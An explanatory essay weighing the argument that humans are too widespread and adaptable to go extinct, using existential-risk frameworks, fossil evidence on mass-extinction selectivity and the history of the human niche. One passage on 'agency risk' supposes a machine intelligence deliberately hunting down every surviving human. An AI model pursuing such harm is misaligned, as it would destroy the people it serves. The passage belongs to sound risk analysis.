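# Whether a species as widespread and adaptable as humanity can be wiped out

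## The argument that humans are too widespread to be wiped out

Human extinction is the death of every human being. It will presumably come one day, since nearly every species that has ever lived has died out. Researchers who study the risk mostly ask whether an event in the coming decades or centuries could cause it early. Their candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). A common reply is that any of these might kill a great many people, perhaps most, but could hardly kill everyone, because there are too many humans in too many places. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026.

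Biologists reason in much the same way about other animals. A generalist, such as a raccoon, can live in many habitats and eat many foods, while a specialist depends on few, like the koala, which eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. A species with a narrow diet and a small geographic range (the area over which it lives) is vulnerable because one bad change in one place may wipe it out. The palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich, writing in The Conversation in 2020, contrasted polar bears and pandas, which have small ranges and are at risk, with brown bears and red foxes, which have huge ranges and are doing well. According to Longrich, humans have the largest range of any mammal.

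Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for human survival runs roughly like this:

1. Humans have a very wide range. They live on every continent and on remote islands, in desert, tundra and rainforest, so the loss of one habitat leaves people in others.
2. Humans are abundant. Even a tiny surviving fraction would be a large number of people.
3. Humans are generalists. They eat thousands of species of plant and animal, so the failure of one food, or of many, need not starve them.
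4. Humans learn. They can change their behaviour in years or minutes, where other species have to wait generations for their genes to change.
5. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill every one of these people, or leave the survivors unable to carry on.

Therefore a catastrophe that kills most of humanity is very unlikely to end the species.

Longrich states the premises about range, numbers, diet and learning outright, and gives most weight to learning. The fifth premise is implicit, but without it the other four are only a list of advantages. The argument is strongest when the advantages work together. If a run of cold summers ruins inland farming, people on the coast can still fish, and others can learn from them. The conclusion is modest. Longrich thinks extinction is inevitable in the long run, and claims only that humans could easily last another 250,000 years and would probably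 survive even the loss of civilisation, by scavenging, subsistence farming or hunting and gathering.

An earlier Gizmodo article made a simpler case for the same view, arguing that humans are adaptable and so numerous that if six billion people died, a billion would remain. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer recounts that he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, began their 2025 study of AI and extinction with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out.

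Longrich also lists several weak points in human biology. Humans are large and warm-blooded, so they need a lot of food all the time. Turtles and snakes can go months without eating, but even a brief break in the food chain is dangerous to a big animal with a fast metabolism. A varied diet doesn't help if nearly everything edible fails in the same season. Humans also breed slowly, with long generations and few offspring, which makes it hard to recover from a population crash and slows natural selection. Longrich blames slow breeding for the extinction of mammoths and ground sloths, which could not replace the animals that hunters killed. Learning makes up for much of the slowness of human genetic change, but does much less to offset the many years a child takes to grow up.

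### Four outcomes

People who use the argument tend to go from "some humans would survive" to "humanity would be all right", but only the first claim follows from the premises. Four outcomes need separate names.

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage worldwide, such as killing a tenth or more of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. In *Resetting the frame*, Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) set the threshold at a tenth of humanity killed, or damage on a similar scale. In *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call a loss of 10% of humanity "decimation" and a loss of 25% a global catastrophe, in each case with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They chose 10% as a loss with some precedent and 25% as one without, but concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary.

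Civilisational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power systems. Luisa Rodriguez's definition, from research funded by the Forethought Foundation, also requires nearly all of these systems to be down at once for more than six months. Mass death would not necessarily cause such a collapse. Rodriguez considered a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact, and concluded that at least some regions would probably keep their systems running. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system worldwide would fail in that case, though a few disagreed.

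An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential while people are still alive. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* against equating the term with extinction, because humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, if only through the heat death of the universe. An extinction that comes after humanity has lasted as long as physics allows is hardly a catastrophe in the intended sense. However, in a law of December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress defined "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which leaves out cases where people survive with their prospects ruined.

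The adaptability argument addresses only extinction, the narrowest of the four. Someone could accept every premise and still think a global catastrophe likely this century, or expect an existential catastrophe, such as one in which a few million survivors never rebuild anything like an industrial society.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a simple calculation. The table takes a round figure of 8 billion people.

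| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Each additional nine in the percentage lost divides the number of survivors by ten, and the number falls below one person at ten nines, a loss of 99.99999999%. Whether 8,000 people could keep the species going depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a given chance of lasting for a given time.

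Probability theory appears to strengthen the argument. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a disaster, independently of everyone else, the expected number of survivors would be 8,000. The chance that nobody survives would be (1 − 0.000001) raised to the power of 8 billion, or about e^(−8,000), which is effectively zero. For extinction to have a 50% chance, each person's chance of survival would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

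But that result depends mostly on the assumption that people survive or die independently, which is usually false. People in a disaster tend to live or die together, because they share a food supply, an atmosphere or an infection. A common cause is a single event or condition that can destroy many separate groups at once. If there is one, such as poison in the air everywhere, the number of people matters far less because their chances of survival are not separate.

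The bottom row of the table is misleading for a related reason. A disaster that kills 99.9999% of people has not, strictly, caused extinction. But Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg observe in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that anything that threatens so high a proportion must have some way of reaching essentially everyone. There is then less reason to think the last 8,000 are safe, because the disaster may not have reached them yet. Whether anyone survives depends on how the disaster kills people, which the percentage doesn't show.

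### Three stages and three defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, then all at the University of Oxford, describe that process in three stages. First, something starts to do serious damage. Next, the damage grows into a global catastrophe. Finally, in what they call the endgame, the catastrophe reaches the remaining survivors or stops them from recovering.

There is a defence against each stage. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting. People tend to avoid activities that hurt them, so a dangerous process must either need very little human help, like an asteroid, or occur despite that tendency, for example because the harm is unforeseen or somebody intends it. Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. People may cooperate to limit great harm once they see it, so the process will become global only if it hampers their cooperation or already has too much momentum.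 Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Here Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite facts much like Longrich's: people live scattered over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time or with several years of stored food.

Extinction requires all three defences to fail, so its probability from a given cause over a given period is a product:

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global, given start) × P(everyone, given global)

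Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 10% chance this century that a dangerous engineered virus gets loose, a 20% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. A pessimist who accepts the first two numbers but puts the last at 10% gets 1 in 500. The two estimates differ a hundredfold only because of the disagreement over how likely a global catastrophe is to end in extinction.

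The adaptability argument mainly concerns that last factor, P(everyone, given global). Wide range, large numbers and a varied diet do almost nothing to stop a war from starting. Learning is a partial exception, since people can also use it to prevent and contain disasters. Longrich says that humans have so far escaped the traps they set for themselves, and cites nuclear treaties, pollution controls, family planning, cheap solar power and vaccines. These examples of prevention and response are evidence that people can keep a danger from becoming a global catastrophe, but they are rather weak evidence about what would happen to the survivors of one.

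The last factor also varies enormously by cause, and a low value for the typical catastrophe can hide this variation. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of global catastrophe. For nine of them the chance of extinction is one in a million, and for the tenth it is one in ten. The adaptability argument would be right about the first nine, but the average chance of extinction would still be about one in a hundred, almost all of it from the tenth.

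The factor also changes over time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation and global interdependence may be weakening resilience, and that two catastrophes in short succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

### How a catastrophe could reach the last survivors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the possible exceptional causes by how they overcome humanity's resilience. They think a catastrophe is too unlikely to reach everyone by chance, so there has to be a mechanism. They name five, three of which kill people directly.

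A *ubiquity risk* is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a deadly gamma-ray burst (a flash of radiation from space) that strikes the whole planet, and a toxin that spreads through the atmosphere in sufficient quantity. Being widespread does not protect humanity from such a risk, because no place people could be is unaffected.

A *vector risk* travels with people or with something they carry. The obvious example is a pandemic, if the disease is deadly enough and incubates for long enough to spread everywhere before anyone reacts. Other possible examples are ideas that spread from person to person and technological devices that people carry everywhere. Being widespread protects humanity less when people's travel also spreads the danger. But to wipe out humanity, a vector would have to reach even the people who are hardest to reach, such as submarine crews,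 isolated peoples and the occupants of shelters.

An *agency risk* comes from an agent, such as a human or a machine intelligence, that is deliberately trying to reach everybody. Of the five mechanisms, this is the hardest for the adaptability argument to answer, because that argument assumes a catastrophe happens once and then leaves people to adapt. An agent can anticipate where survivors will go and respond to their plans. A weak agent would fail despite its intent, but hiding, moving or storing food protects people less as the agent becomes more capable.

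The other two mechanisms leave people alive at first. A *habitat risk* damages the environment so badly that it can no longer easily support human life. Dust from a large asteroid impact might stop people from growing food for many years, or an environmental change might push the average number of viable offspring below replacement. In the second case, nobody would have to die early. A *capability risk* removes an ability that a society needs to last, and it can take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a social structure that prevents people from adapting to new circumstances, which would remove the adaptability that Longrich's argument relies on most.

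Nuclear war can lead to extinction either by destroying humanity's habitat or by permanently reducing its capabilities. In one scenario described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a faulty early-warning system sets off a nuclear war, soot causes years of cold and dim light (a nuclear winter), and humanity dies out because its habitat has failed. In another, a conventional war escalates to a nuclear one, and some people survive whatever happens to the climate. They never rebuild, and much later humanity dies out in a catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Judged only by whether anyone survived, humanity would have come through that second war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the likelihood of such a permanent loss of capability an open and important question.

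## Which species survive mass extinctions

The case for human survival rests mainly on the idea from biology that a wide range, large numbers and a broad niche (the variety of foods and conditions a species can live on) protect a species from extinction. The fossil record provides a test of this idea because it includes thousands of kinds of animal that died out and many that didn't. Most of the losses were background extinctions, which happen in ordinary times from natural causes. The rest came in mass extinctions, when a large share of the world's species disappeared within a geologically short time. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, count five major ones in the past 550 million years. The best known is the end-Cretaceous extinction of 66 million years ago, when an asteroid hit what is now Mexico and all the dinosaurs except birds died out.

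Mass extinctions are the more relevant test for humans, since anything that could kill everyone would have to act worldwide. A wide geographic range has also protected animals least during mass extinctions.

### How researchers measure range and extinction

Palaeontologists usually count genera rather than species, because collectors can often identify a fossil only to its genus. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as *Mytilus*, which contains several kinds of mussel. Most of the evidence concerns genera of clams, snails and other shelled sea creatures, which leave far more fossils than land animals do.

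Researchers measure a genus's range by mapping the sites where it occurs in a given interval of geological time, usually several million years long. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) uses the greatest distance over the Earth's surface between any two sites. In *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity*, the palaeontologist David Jablonski counted how many of 16 biogeographic provinces a genus occupied, each a region of sea with its own typical mix of animals. Habitat breadth is the variety of environments in which a genus lived. Fossils don't show how many individuals were alive, so instead of population size researchers use local abundance, meaning how common a genus was in the places where it lived.

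Paleontologists treat a genus as extinct after the last time interval in which anyone has found its fossils. If a genus left few fossils, collectors may miss its last few million years and also underestimate its range, so poor sampling alone can make a narrow range appear to raise extinction risk. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events*, a study of brachiopods (shellfish that resemble clams but are not close relatives), found that the number of sites where a genus occurred was the most consistent predictor of apparent extinction in ordinary intervals. Either real vulnerability or patchy collecting could produce that pattern.

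Monarrez and colleagues reduced the problem with capture-mark-recapture, a technique from wildlife ecology. Biologists tag animals, catch some of them again later, and estimate how many survived while allowing for live animals they failed to catch. Here each genus plays the part of a tagged animal, and each slice of time is another attempt to catch it. The researchers then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

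ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × range

Here q is the probability that a genus dies out in a given interval, so q / (1 − q) is its odds of extinction. The parameter a is the general level of risk, and b is the effect of range. A wide range gives strong protection if b is strongly negative, but makes little difference if b is close to zero.

### Range, habitat and numbers in ordinary times

*Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity* (Harnik, Simpson and Payne, 2012) compared range, habitat breadth and local abundance in about 6,500 marine genera over 500 million years. Each trait can be high or low, which gives eight combinations, and seven of them are rare in at least one sense. False killer whales, for example, are few in number but live in oceans worldwide. Erect-crested penguins are fairly abundant, but only on remote islands off New Zealand.

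Among ocean animals in the fossil record, geographic range affected extinction risk most, habitat breadth came second, and local abundance had little effect. Genera with both a small range and a narrow choice of habitats were six times as likely to go extinct as common genera, according to a 2012 press release, *Fossil study helps pinpoint extinction risks for ocean animals*. Live Science's *Fossil Record Shows Species Need to Spread Out to Survive* gives the sixfold figure for small range alone, and reports that the ability to live in varied habitats cut the risk for small-range genera by 30%.

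The underlying results are relative odds, which are easy to misread as relative probabilities. Suppose 5% of common genera die out, so their odds of extinction are 5 to 95. Six times those odds is 30 to 95, a probability of 24%, which is a little under five times the original risk. If half of the common genera died out, six times the odds would mean a probability of 86%, less than double the original risk.

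The result for abundance weakens the argument that humans are safe because there are 8 billion of them. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* reports the same lack of effect in marine plankton. But local abundance is not the same as total population, which depends on both density and the area a species occupies. Density may add little safety because a single local disaster can still hit a dense population in a small area. The fossil results don't rule out that a large worldwide population helps a species survive.

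They may also understate the value of being a generalist. An animal that tolerates many environments can spread to more places, so part of the benefit of being a generalist will appear in the data as a benefit of having a wide range. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* supports this, since genera that lived in more environments tended both to spread further and to last longer.

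There is some evidence that a broad range helps single species survive as well. *Marine extinction risk shaped by trait-environment interactions over 500 million years* (Orzechowski et al., 2015) pooled published studies of fossil clams and snails. The odds of survival were on average three times as high for genera and species with broad ranges (more than 2,500 km for a genus and more than 500 km for a species).

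All these comparisons are between animals that were widespread and animals that were not, whereas a catastrophe would shrink the wide range that humans already have. In *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026) examined 2,600 changes in range among 1,215 marine genera over the past 23 million years. Genera that lost more of their range were more likely to die out, but the effect of the loss largely disappeared once they held the size of the range constant.

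Suppose one genus's range shrinks from 10,000 km across to 2,000 km, and another's from 1,000 km to 200 km. Both have lost 80%, but the genus that still spans 2,000 km is probably much safer. The percentage lost still matters, since the model that predicted extinction best used both the size of the range and the change in it. If the same is true of people, the amount of habitable territory a disaster leaves matters more than the share it removes. However, the study's time slices average about 5 million years, so it can't show what happens to a species that loses most of its range in a single year.

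### Why range protects less in a mass extinction

Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, tested how range affected the survival of seabed invertebrates from the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago, almost to the present. Widespread genera survived better through most of that time, but in mass extinctions range protected them less than the model predicted. Payne and Finnegan attributed this to disturbances that affected the whole world at once.

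Harnik gives the other half of the explanation in the 2012 press release. Environmental change seldom hits every area equally, so if something terrible happens in part of a species' range, populations elsewhere survive. A simple model shows how far that protection goes. Suppose a species lives in n separate regions. Over some period each region has a probability p of losing its whole population, independently of the others, and there is also a probability c of a common cause that destroys every region together. Then:

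P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If a species lives in ten regions and has an independent 50% chance of dying out in each, local disasters alone will wipe it out about one time in a thousand. With twenty regions, the chance is about one in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that kills the species everywhere, the total risk is about 1.1% with ten regions and 1.0% with twenty, and adding regions can't bring it below 1%. This calculation is simplified, because in real mass extinctions the damage reaches almost everywhere but is worse in some places than in others.

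Monarrez and colleagues' data on 6,562 genera in five classes of seabed animal suggest a similar pattern. In ordinary intervals, genera with narrow ranges were more likely to go extinct in all five classes. In mass extinctions, the effect of range shrank in every class. It remained detectable in bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives) and snails, but not in trilobites or either of the two brachiopod classes.

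The trilobite and brachiopod results are less decisive than they seem. For each of those three classes, the best-supported model gave range the same effect in mass extinctions as in ordinary times. The effect lost significance only when Monarrez and colleagues averaged over several models, and they had data from only five mass extinctions, compared with 81 ordinary intervals. It seems fairly safe to conclude that range protects less in a mass extinction, but the evidence that it doesn't protect some animals at all is much weaker.

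On land, a wide range seems to have given even less protection. Dunhill and Wills (2015), in *Geographic range did not confer resilience to extinction in terrestrial vertebrates*, studied 857 genera of land vertebrates from the Triassic and Jurassic periods. The end-Triassic extinction separates the two periods, about 201 million years ago. It coincided with massive volcanic eruptions and rapid climate change, and the University of Bath estimates that around 80% of species were lost. Dunhill and Wills sorted the genera into larger groups and found that, over the two periods as a whole, groups that were expanding their range were also gaining genera. This link disappeared in the interval leading up to the extinction.

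Phytosaurs, which were crocodile-like reptiles, and theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds later evolved, had similar geographic ranges just before the end-Triassic extinction. The phytosaurs died out, while the theropods' diversity remained stable and they then spread further.

This is indirect evidence about any one species, since it tracks the growth and decline of whole groups. Each time slice also covers at least 2 million years, while the extinction took less than 1 million, so the data mix the crisis with calmer years. Dunhill and Wills think this makes the breakdown more striking, because the calmer years should have obscured it.

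At the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, a wide range again seems to have helped little. In an interview with Cottam (2023), *Would we survive a mass extinction?*, the palaeobiologist Thomas Halliday describes eruptions that heated the planet while the oceans lost 76% of their oxygen. Survival then depended heavily on what an animal's body could tolerate. Payne and colleagues report that losses were greatest among sea animals with heavy shells or skeletons and simple systems for breathing and circulation, which would have coped badly with warm, acidic water that was short of oxygen.

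Even then, location mattered. *Tetrapod distribution and temperature rise during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* (Bernardi, Petti and Benton, 2018) found that the distribution of four-limbed land animals shifted 10 to 15 degrees of latitude towards the poles, which fits a move away from extreme heat near the equator. A worldwide change can leave some places habitable, and a widespread species is more likely to have members in or near them. How much this helps depends on the size of the change. The University of Oxford's *New study reveals insight into which animals are most vulnerable to extinction* reports that geographic range was the strongest predictor of risk for marine invertebrates, but that the magnitude of climate change mattered too. Cooper Malanoski, who worked on that study, concludes in a thesis that even the most resilient groups can be overwhelmed.

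### Why widespread clams did better at the end of the Cretaceous

The end-Cretaceous extinction is the best evidence for the view that a wide range still helps during a global catastrophe. Jablonski examined 289 genera of marine bivalves alive just before it. Of the genera that lived in only one or two provinces, 70% died out, compared with 20% of those that lived in eight or more. Victims had typically occupied two provinces and survivors four. Range alone predicted survival about as well as range, body size and the number of species in each genus combined.

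Jablonski suggests a way to reconcile this with the weaker effect of range in mass extinctions generally. In ordinary times, extinction risk falls steeply as geographic range increases, and is close to zero for the most widespread genera. In a mass extinction, the risk rises for genera with ranges of every size, and probably varies less with range.

| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval (invented figures) | 20% | 1% |
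| End-Cretaceous bivalves | 70% | 20% |

In this example, widespread genera still do better in the mass extinction, but their advantage falls from twentyfold to 3.5-fold, and their own risk of extinction is twenty times as high as before. A wide range helps a genus survive but does not make it safe. Jablonski points out that a loss of 20% among the most widespread genera is extraordinary. It would be like losing a fifth of today's mussels, scallops and similarly widespread animals.

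Dunhill and Wills found that a wide range gave land vertebrates no protection in the end-Triassic extinction. They suggest that the causes of the end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions may explain the difference between them. An asteroid does its worst damage near the point of impact, and Payne and colleagues note that sea urchins suffered significantly heavier losses close to the crater, so animals on the far side of the world had some advantage, whereas volcanic gases that change the climate have no single point of impact.

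The cause of the extinction can't be the whole explanation, though. When Monarrez and colleagues removed the end-Cretaceous extinction from their data, the results for bivalves and snails did not change significantly, which suggests that range gave these animals some protection in other mass extinctions too. The kind of animal may matter just as much. Jablonski warns that sparse data may not reveal a weak relationship between range and survival, and land vertebrates leave a much patchier fossil record than clams. The two studies differ in their animals, disasters and methods, so they can't show on their own which difference explains their different results.

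### Body size and diet after the asteroid

Small animals were more likely than large ones to survive the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, but only in some groups. The small mammals and the birds that outlived the other dinosaurs have encouraged the broader idea that small animals survive mass extinctions and large ones don't. Payne and colleagues report that larger fish, lizards and snakes were hit harder, but found no size bias among bivalves and snails. Large size was a disadvantage even among foraminifera, which are single-celled organisms with shells. In *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions*, the median size of the genera that died out was 3.89 times that of the survivors.

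According to Payne and colleagues, body size had no general link with extinction among land mammals until the Pleistocene, the epoch of the recent ice ages, when many of the largest mammals disappeared.

Small land animals have two advantages in a disaster like the asteroid impact. They breed sooner, so they don't have to survive as long to replace themselves, and many of them can hide. Halliday notes that ground squirrels at a US nuclear testing ground lived through repeated explosions by sheltering in burrows only a foot or two deep, and thinks burrowing is the sort of trait to expect in the small mammals that survived the impact.

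The evidence on diet is mixed. At Hell Creek in Montana, where the rocks span the end of the Cretaceous, Halliday sees clear signs that insects with varied diets did better than more specialised ones. But Jablonski found that the way marine animals fed had no bearing on whether their genus survived. *Living fast in the Triassic* reports that some researchers credit a generalist diet of tough plants for the success of *Lystrosaurus*, a stout relative of the mammals that survived the end-Permian extinction in remarkable numbers.

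A human-sized omnivore's diet would have helped it survive, but its body would have been a disadvantage. Halliday calls humans the ultimate generalists, but also lists size, diet and slow reproduction among the traits that suit them poorly to a mass extinction. Diet can be both a strength and a weakness because, as Longrich stressed, a large warm-blooded animal needs a lot of food, however varied. Humans' chances are hard to estimate more exactly. A trend among lizards and snakes doesn't give a weight above which land animals died, and the surviving mammals' diets would be a closer guide than those of insects. Human survival in a modern impact winter would also depend on stored food and farming.

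### From marine genera to one species of human

The largest difference between the fossil studies and the human case is that the studies track genera, while humanity is a single species. A genus can be widespread because one of its species lives everywhere, or because it has many species that each live somewhere different. Jablonski found that both kinds of genus seem to have survived a mass extinction equally well. But the many species in a genus have different bodies and habits, so some may survive what kills others, while all living humans share the same basic needs for food, warmth and air.

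At least outside mass extinctions, having more species seems to help a genus survive. Jablonski reports that mollusc genera with many widespread species lasted for a median of 130 million years, compared with 32 million for genera with a few localised ones. Foster and colleagues (2023), in *How predictable are mass extinction events?*, likewise identify geographic range and number of species as the main influences on a genus's survival outside mass extinctions. Our genus, *Homo*, has about as wide a range as a land animal can have, but only one living species.

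The 20% loss among widespread bivalves shows only that being widespread has not guaranteed survival, even for the animals it protected best. It does not imply a 20% chance that a similar impact would wipe out humanity, because the figure is the share of many genera that died in one event, and clams differ from people in nearly every relevant way.

The causes of extinction may also differ from those in the past. Nicholas Dulvy, a conservation biologist who commented on Harnik and colleagues' study for Live Science, doubted that past extinctions reveal much about current ones, in which the largest species suffer most. People can hunt down a species, which an asteroid or volcano cannot, and they have destroyed even very abundant ones. The fossil evidence is most useful for disasters that resemble the ancient ones, such as impacts, eruptions and rapid climate change.

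Technology is the strongest reason to expect humans to do better than the fossils suggest. No extinct animal could store years of grain or heat a shelter, and Halliday notes that people have even built a space station to live in a vacuum. But humans are so widespread partly because of technology. If a catastrophe destroyed it, people could survive only in places where they can live without it, which cover a smaller area than they occupy now.

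## How humans came to live almost everywhere, and how near they have come to dying out

People can live in many places without modern technology. Between about 100,000 and 12,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers spread into Arctic lands, high mountains and the tropical rainforests of Asia, Melanesia and the Americas, according to the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*. This supports the argument that humans are hard to wipe out, since a collapse of industry would not by itself make most of the world uninhabitable. But each group survived where it did because of what it had learned or inherited over many generations, and outsiders would have found it harder to live there.

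### A generalist species made up of specialists

Roberts and Stewart (2018) proposed in *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* that humans are generalists as a species, while particular groups specialise in one kind of environment. Patrick Roberts gives the examples of mountain rainforest foragers and Arctic mammoth hunters in *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History). A raccoon that moves from a wood to a suburb can probably feed itself within days, but a rainforest forager who moved to the Arctic would have to learn nearly everything again from somebody else.

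Some of the specialisation is in people's bodies. According to Alex's *The World Is Our Niche*, the best-studied case is high altitude. About 2.4 km above sea level, roughly 27% less oxygen is available, and most people start to run short of it. Lowlanders adjust by making extra red blood cells, but these thicken the blood and can lead to heart trouble and complications in pregnancy. Tibetans largely avoid the problem because they carry variants of at least two genes that limit the number of red blood cells. The Bajau of Southeast Asia, who dive about 70 metres for food without breathing equipment, have unusually large spleens, which appear to help them stay underwater longer.

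Most of what lets people live in different places is knowledge. Some adaptations are inherited and can't be learned, such as the blood traits that help Tibetans live at high altitude. But these matter mainly in extreme environments, and only about 1% of humanity (some 80 million people) lives above 2.4 km.

### How the human niche widened

*Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was much less widespread than it is now. A few groups left Africa early. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* gives dates of around 210,000 years ago for Europe, 177,000 for south-western Asia and 100,000 to 80,000 for China. But people outside Africa today get most of their ancestry from a small population that left only about 50,000 years ago. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human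 niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, conclude that the earlier migrants failed to establish lasting populations.

To find out what had changed, Hallett and colleagues gathered 479 dated layers of human occupation, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, from archaeological sites across Africa. They used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation around each site when people lived there, and compared two statistical models. In one, people always preferred the same conditions, so their territory changed only when the climate did, while in the other their preferences could change. Younger sites are more likely to survive, which would exaggerate any recent expansion, so the researchers drew 100 samples that evened out the number of sites over time. The data strongly favoured the model with changing preferences in 91 of the 100.

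From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used forests and deserts that they had rarely lived in before. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, just as the successful migration out of Africa began. A second expansion started about 29,000 years ago, and people eventually occupied every region and ecosystem in Africa. Hallett and colleagues stress that a wider niche doesn't necessarily mean a larger population, because deserts would have supported few people.

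No single invention seems to explain the change. Andrea Manica, one of Hallett's co-authors, told Zimmer (2025) that the change came from growing social networks and the movement of ideas between groups. In the Max Planck Society's *Homo sapiens' secret of success*, Brian Stewart similarly suggests that food sharing beyond the family and long-distance exchange explain it. Both explanations are plausible, but the layers that show where people lived don't show whom they learned from. If Manica and Stewart are right, human adaptability depends partly on contact between groups, so a catastrophe that cut survivors off from one another would make them less adaptable, even if isolation protected them from infection.

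### Explorers who died where other people lived well

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which Rodriguez summarises, describes how some explorers without local knowledge died. In the 1840s more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic. They were fit, trained and well supplied, but they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did, and they slowly died. The climate can't be the whole reason, because the Inuit had long lived in it. Explorers on the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia and the Narváez expedition in Florida also died, although the climate there was milder and there was more food.

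These men could presumably learn as well as anyone, but they had no teachers and very little time. Much of what the local people knew was specific and far from obvious, and a starving man is unlikely to work it all out before he dies. This qualifies Longrich's main premise, that humans can change their behaviour in years or minutes. People can copy a technique that quickly only if somebody nearby still knows it, and it may have taken centuries to develop.

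A species of generalists can therefore include many specialists in city life. An office worker in Chicago depends on shops, piped water and electricity about as completely as Franklin's men depended on their ships' stores. Many of the 8 billion people cited in the argument for human survival could not live off the land.

Rodriguez accepts that most people wouldn't know how to survive without modern food and water systems, but estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, most of whom probably would. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity and only a tenth of the surviving farmers still had the land and supplies they needed, at least 50 million people could keep feeding themselves and could teach others to do the same.

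Survivors of a catastrophe may fare better than the explorers in some ways. The explorers died in places they didn't know, while many survivors would be on familiar ground, with warehouses of food to live on while they learned. But the explorers had neighbours whose methods worked. In a nuclear winter even an experienced farmer might fail, because the farmer's knowledge would be about a climate that no longer existed.

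### A possible crash 930,000 years ago

The most dramatic claim that humans came close to dying out concerns ancestors who lived long before *Homo sapiens*. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these ancestors went through a population bottleneck, a period in which a population shrinks to a small number of breeding individuals. It estimates that the population fell by almost 99%, leaving only about 1,280 breeding individuals alive at any one time between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

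Hu and colleagues had no DNA from that period. They worked from the genomes of 3,154 living people, using the fact that any two copies of a gene descend from a single copy if you trace them back far enough. Geneticists say that the two lines of descent coalesce at that point. A population of N breeding individuals has 2N copies of each gene, so if people mate at random, two lines have a 1/(2N) chance of coalescing in each generation. The chance that they coalesce within g generations is:

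P = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^g

With generations of 24 years, the proposed bottleneck lasted about 4,900 generations. If the effective population size was 1,280, about 85% of the pairs of ancestral lines that were still separate would have met in a common ancestor during the bottleneck, compared with only about 2% if it was 100,000. A severe bottleneck therefore gives living people an unusually large number of common ancestors from around the same time.

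Hu and colleagues' program, FitCoal, estimates the size of past populations from a tally called the site frequency spectrum, which records how many genetic variants appear in only one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Each possible history of population size implies an expected tally, and FitCoal searches for the history whose expected tally best matches the observed one.

However, very different histories can predict almost the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with a mild decline and no sharp bottleneck, and it predicted nearly the same tally as Hu and colleagues' history. They then simulated genomes from the milder history and analysed them with three programs. Relate and MSMC2 recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck that was not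 in the simulated history.

Deng and colleagues also pointed out a contradiction in the results of Hu and colleagues, who had detected the bottleneck only in African populations. The ancestors of people outside Africa separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago must have happened to the ancestors of both.

*Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that the proposed history with a bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without. *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?* (Taub, 2024) reports a more general doubt from the geneticist Aylwyn Scally, who says that genetic differences between living people carry very little information about anything earlier than about 200,000 years ago. This is because most genetic lines, traced back hundreds of thousands of years, have already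 merged in shared ancestors.

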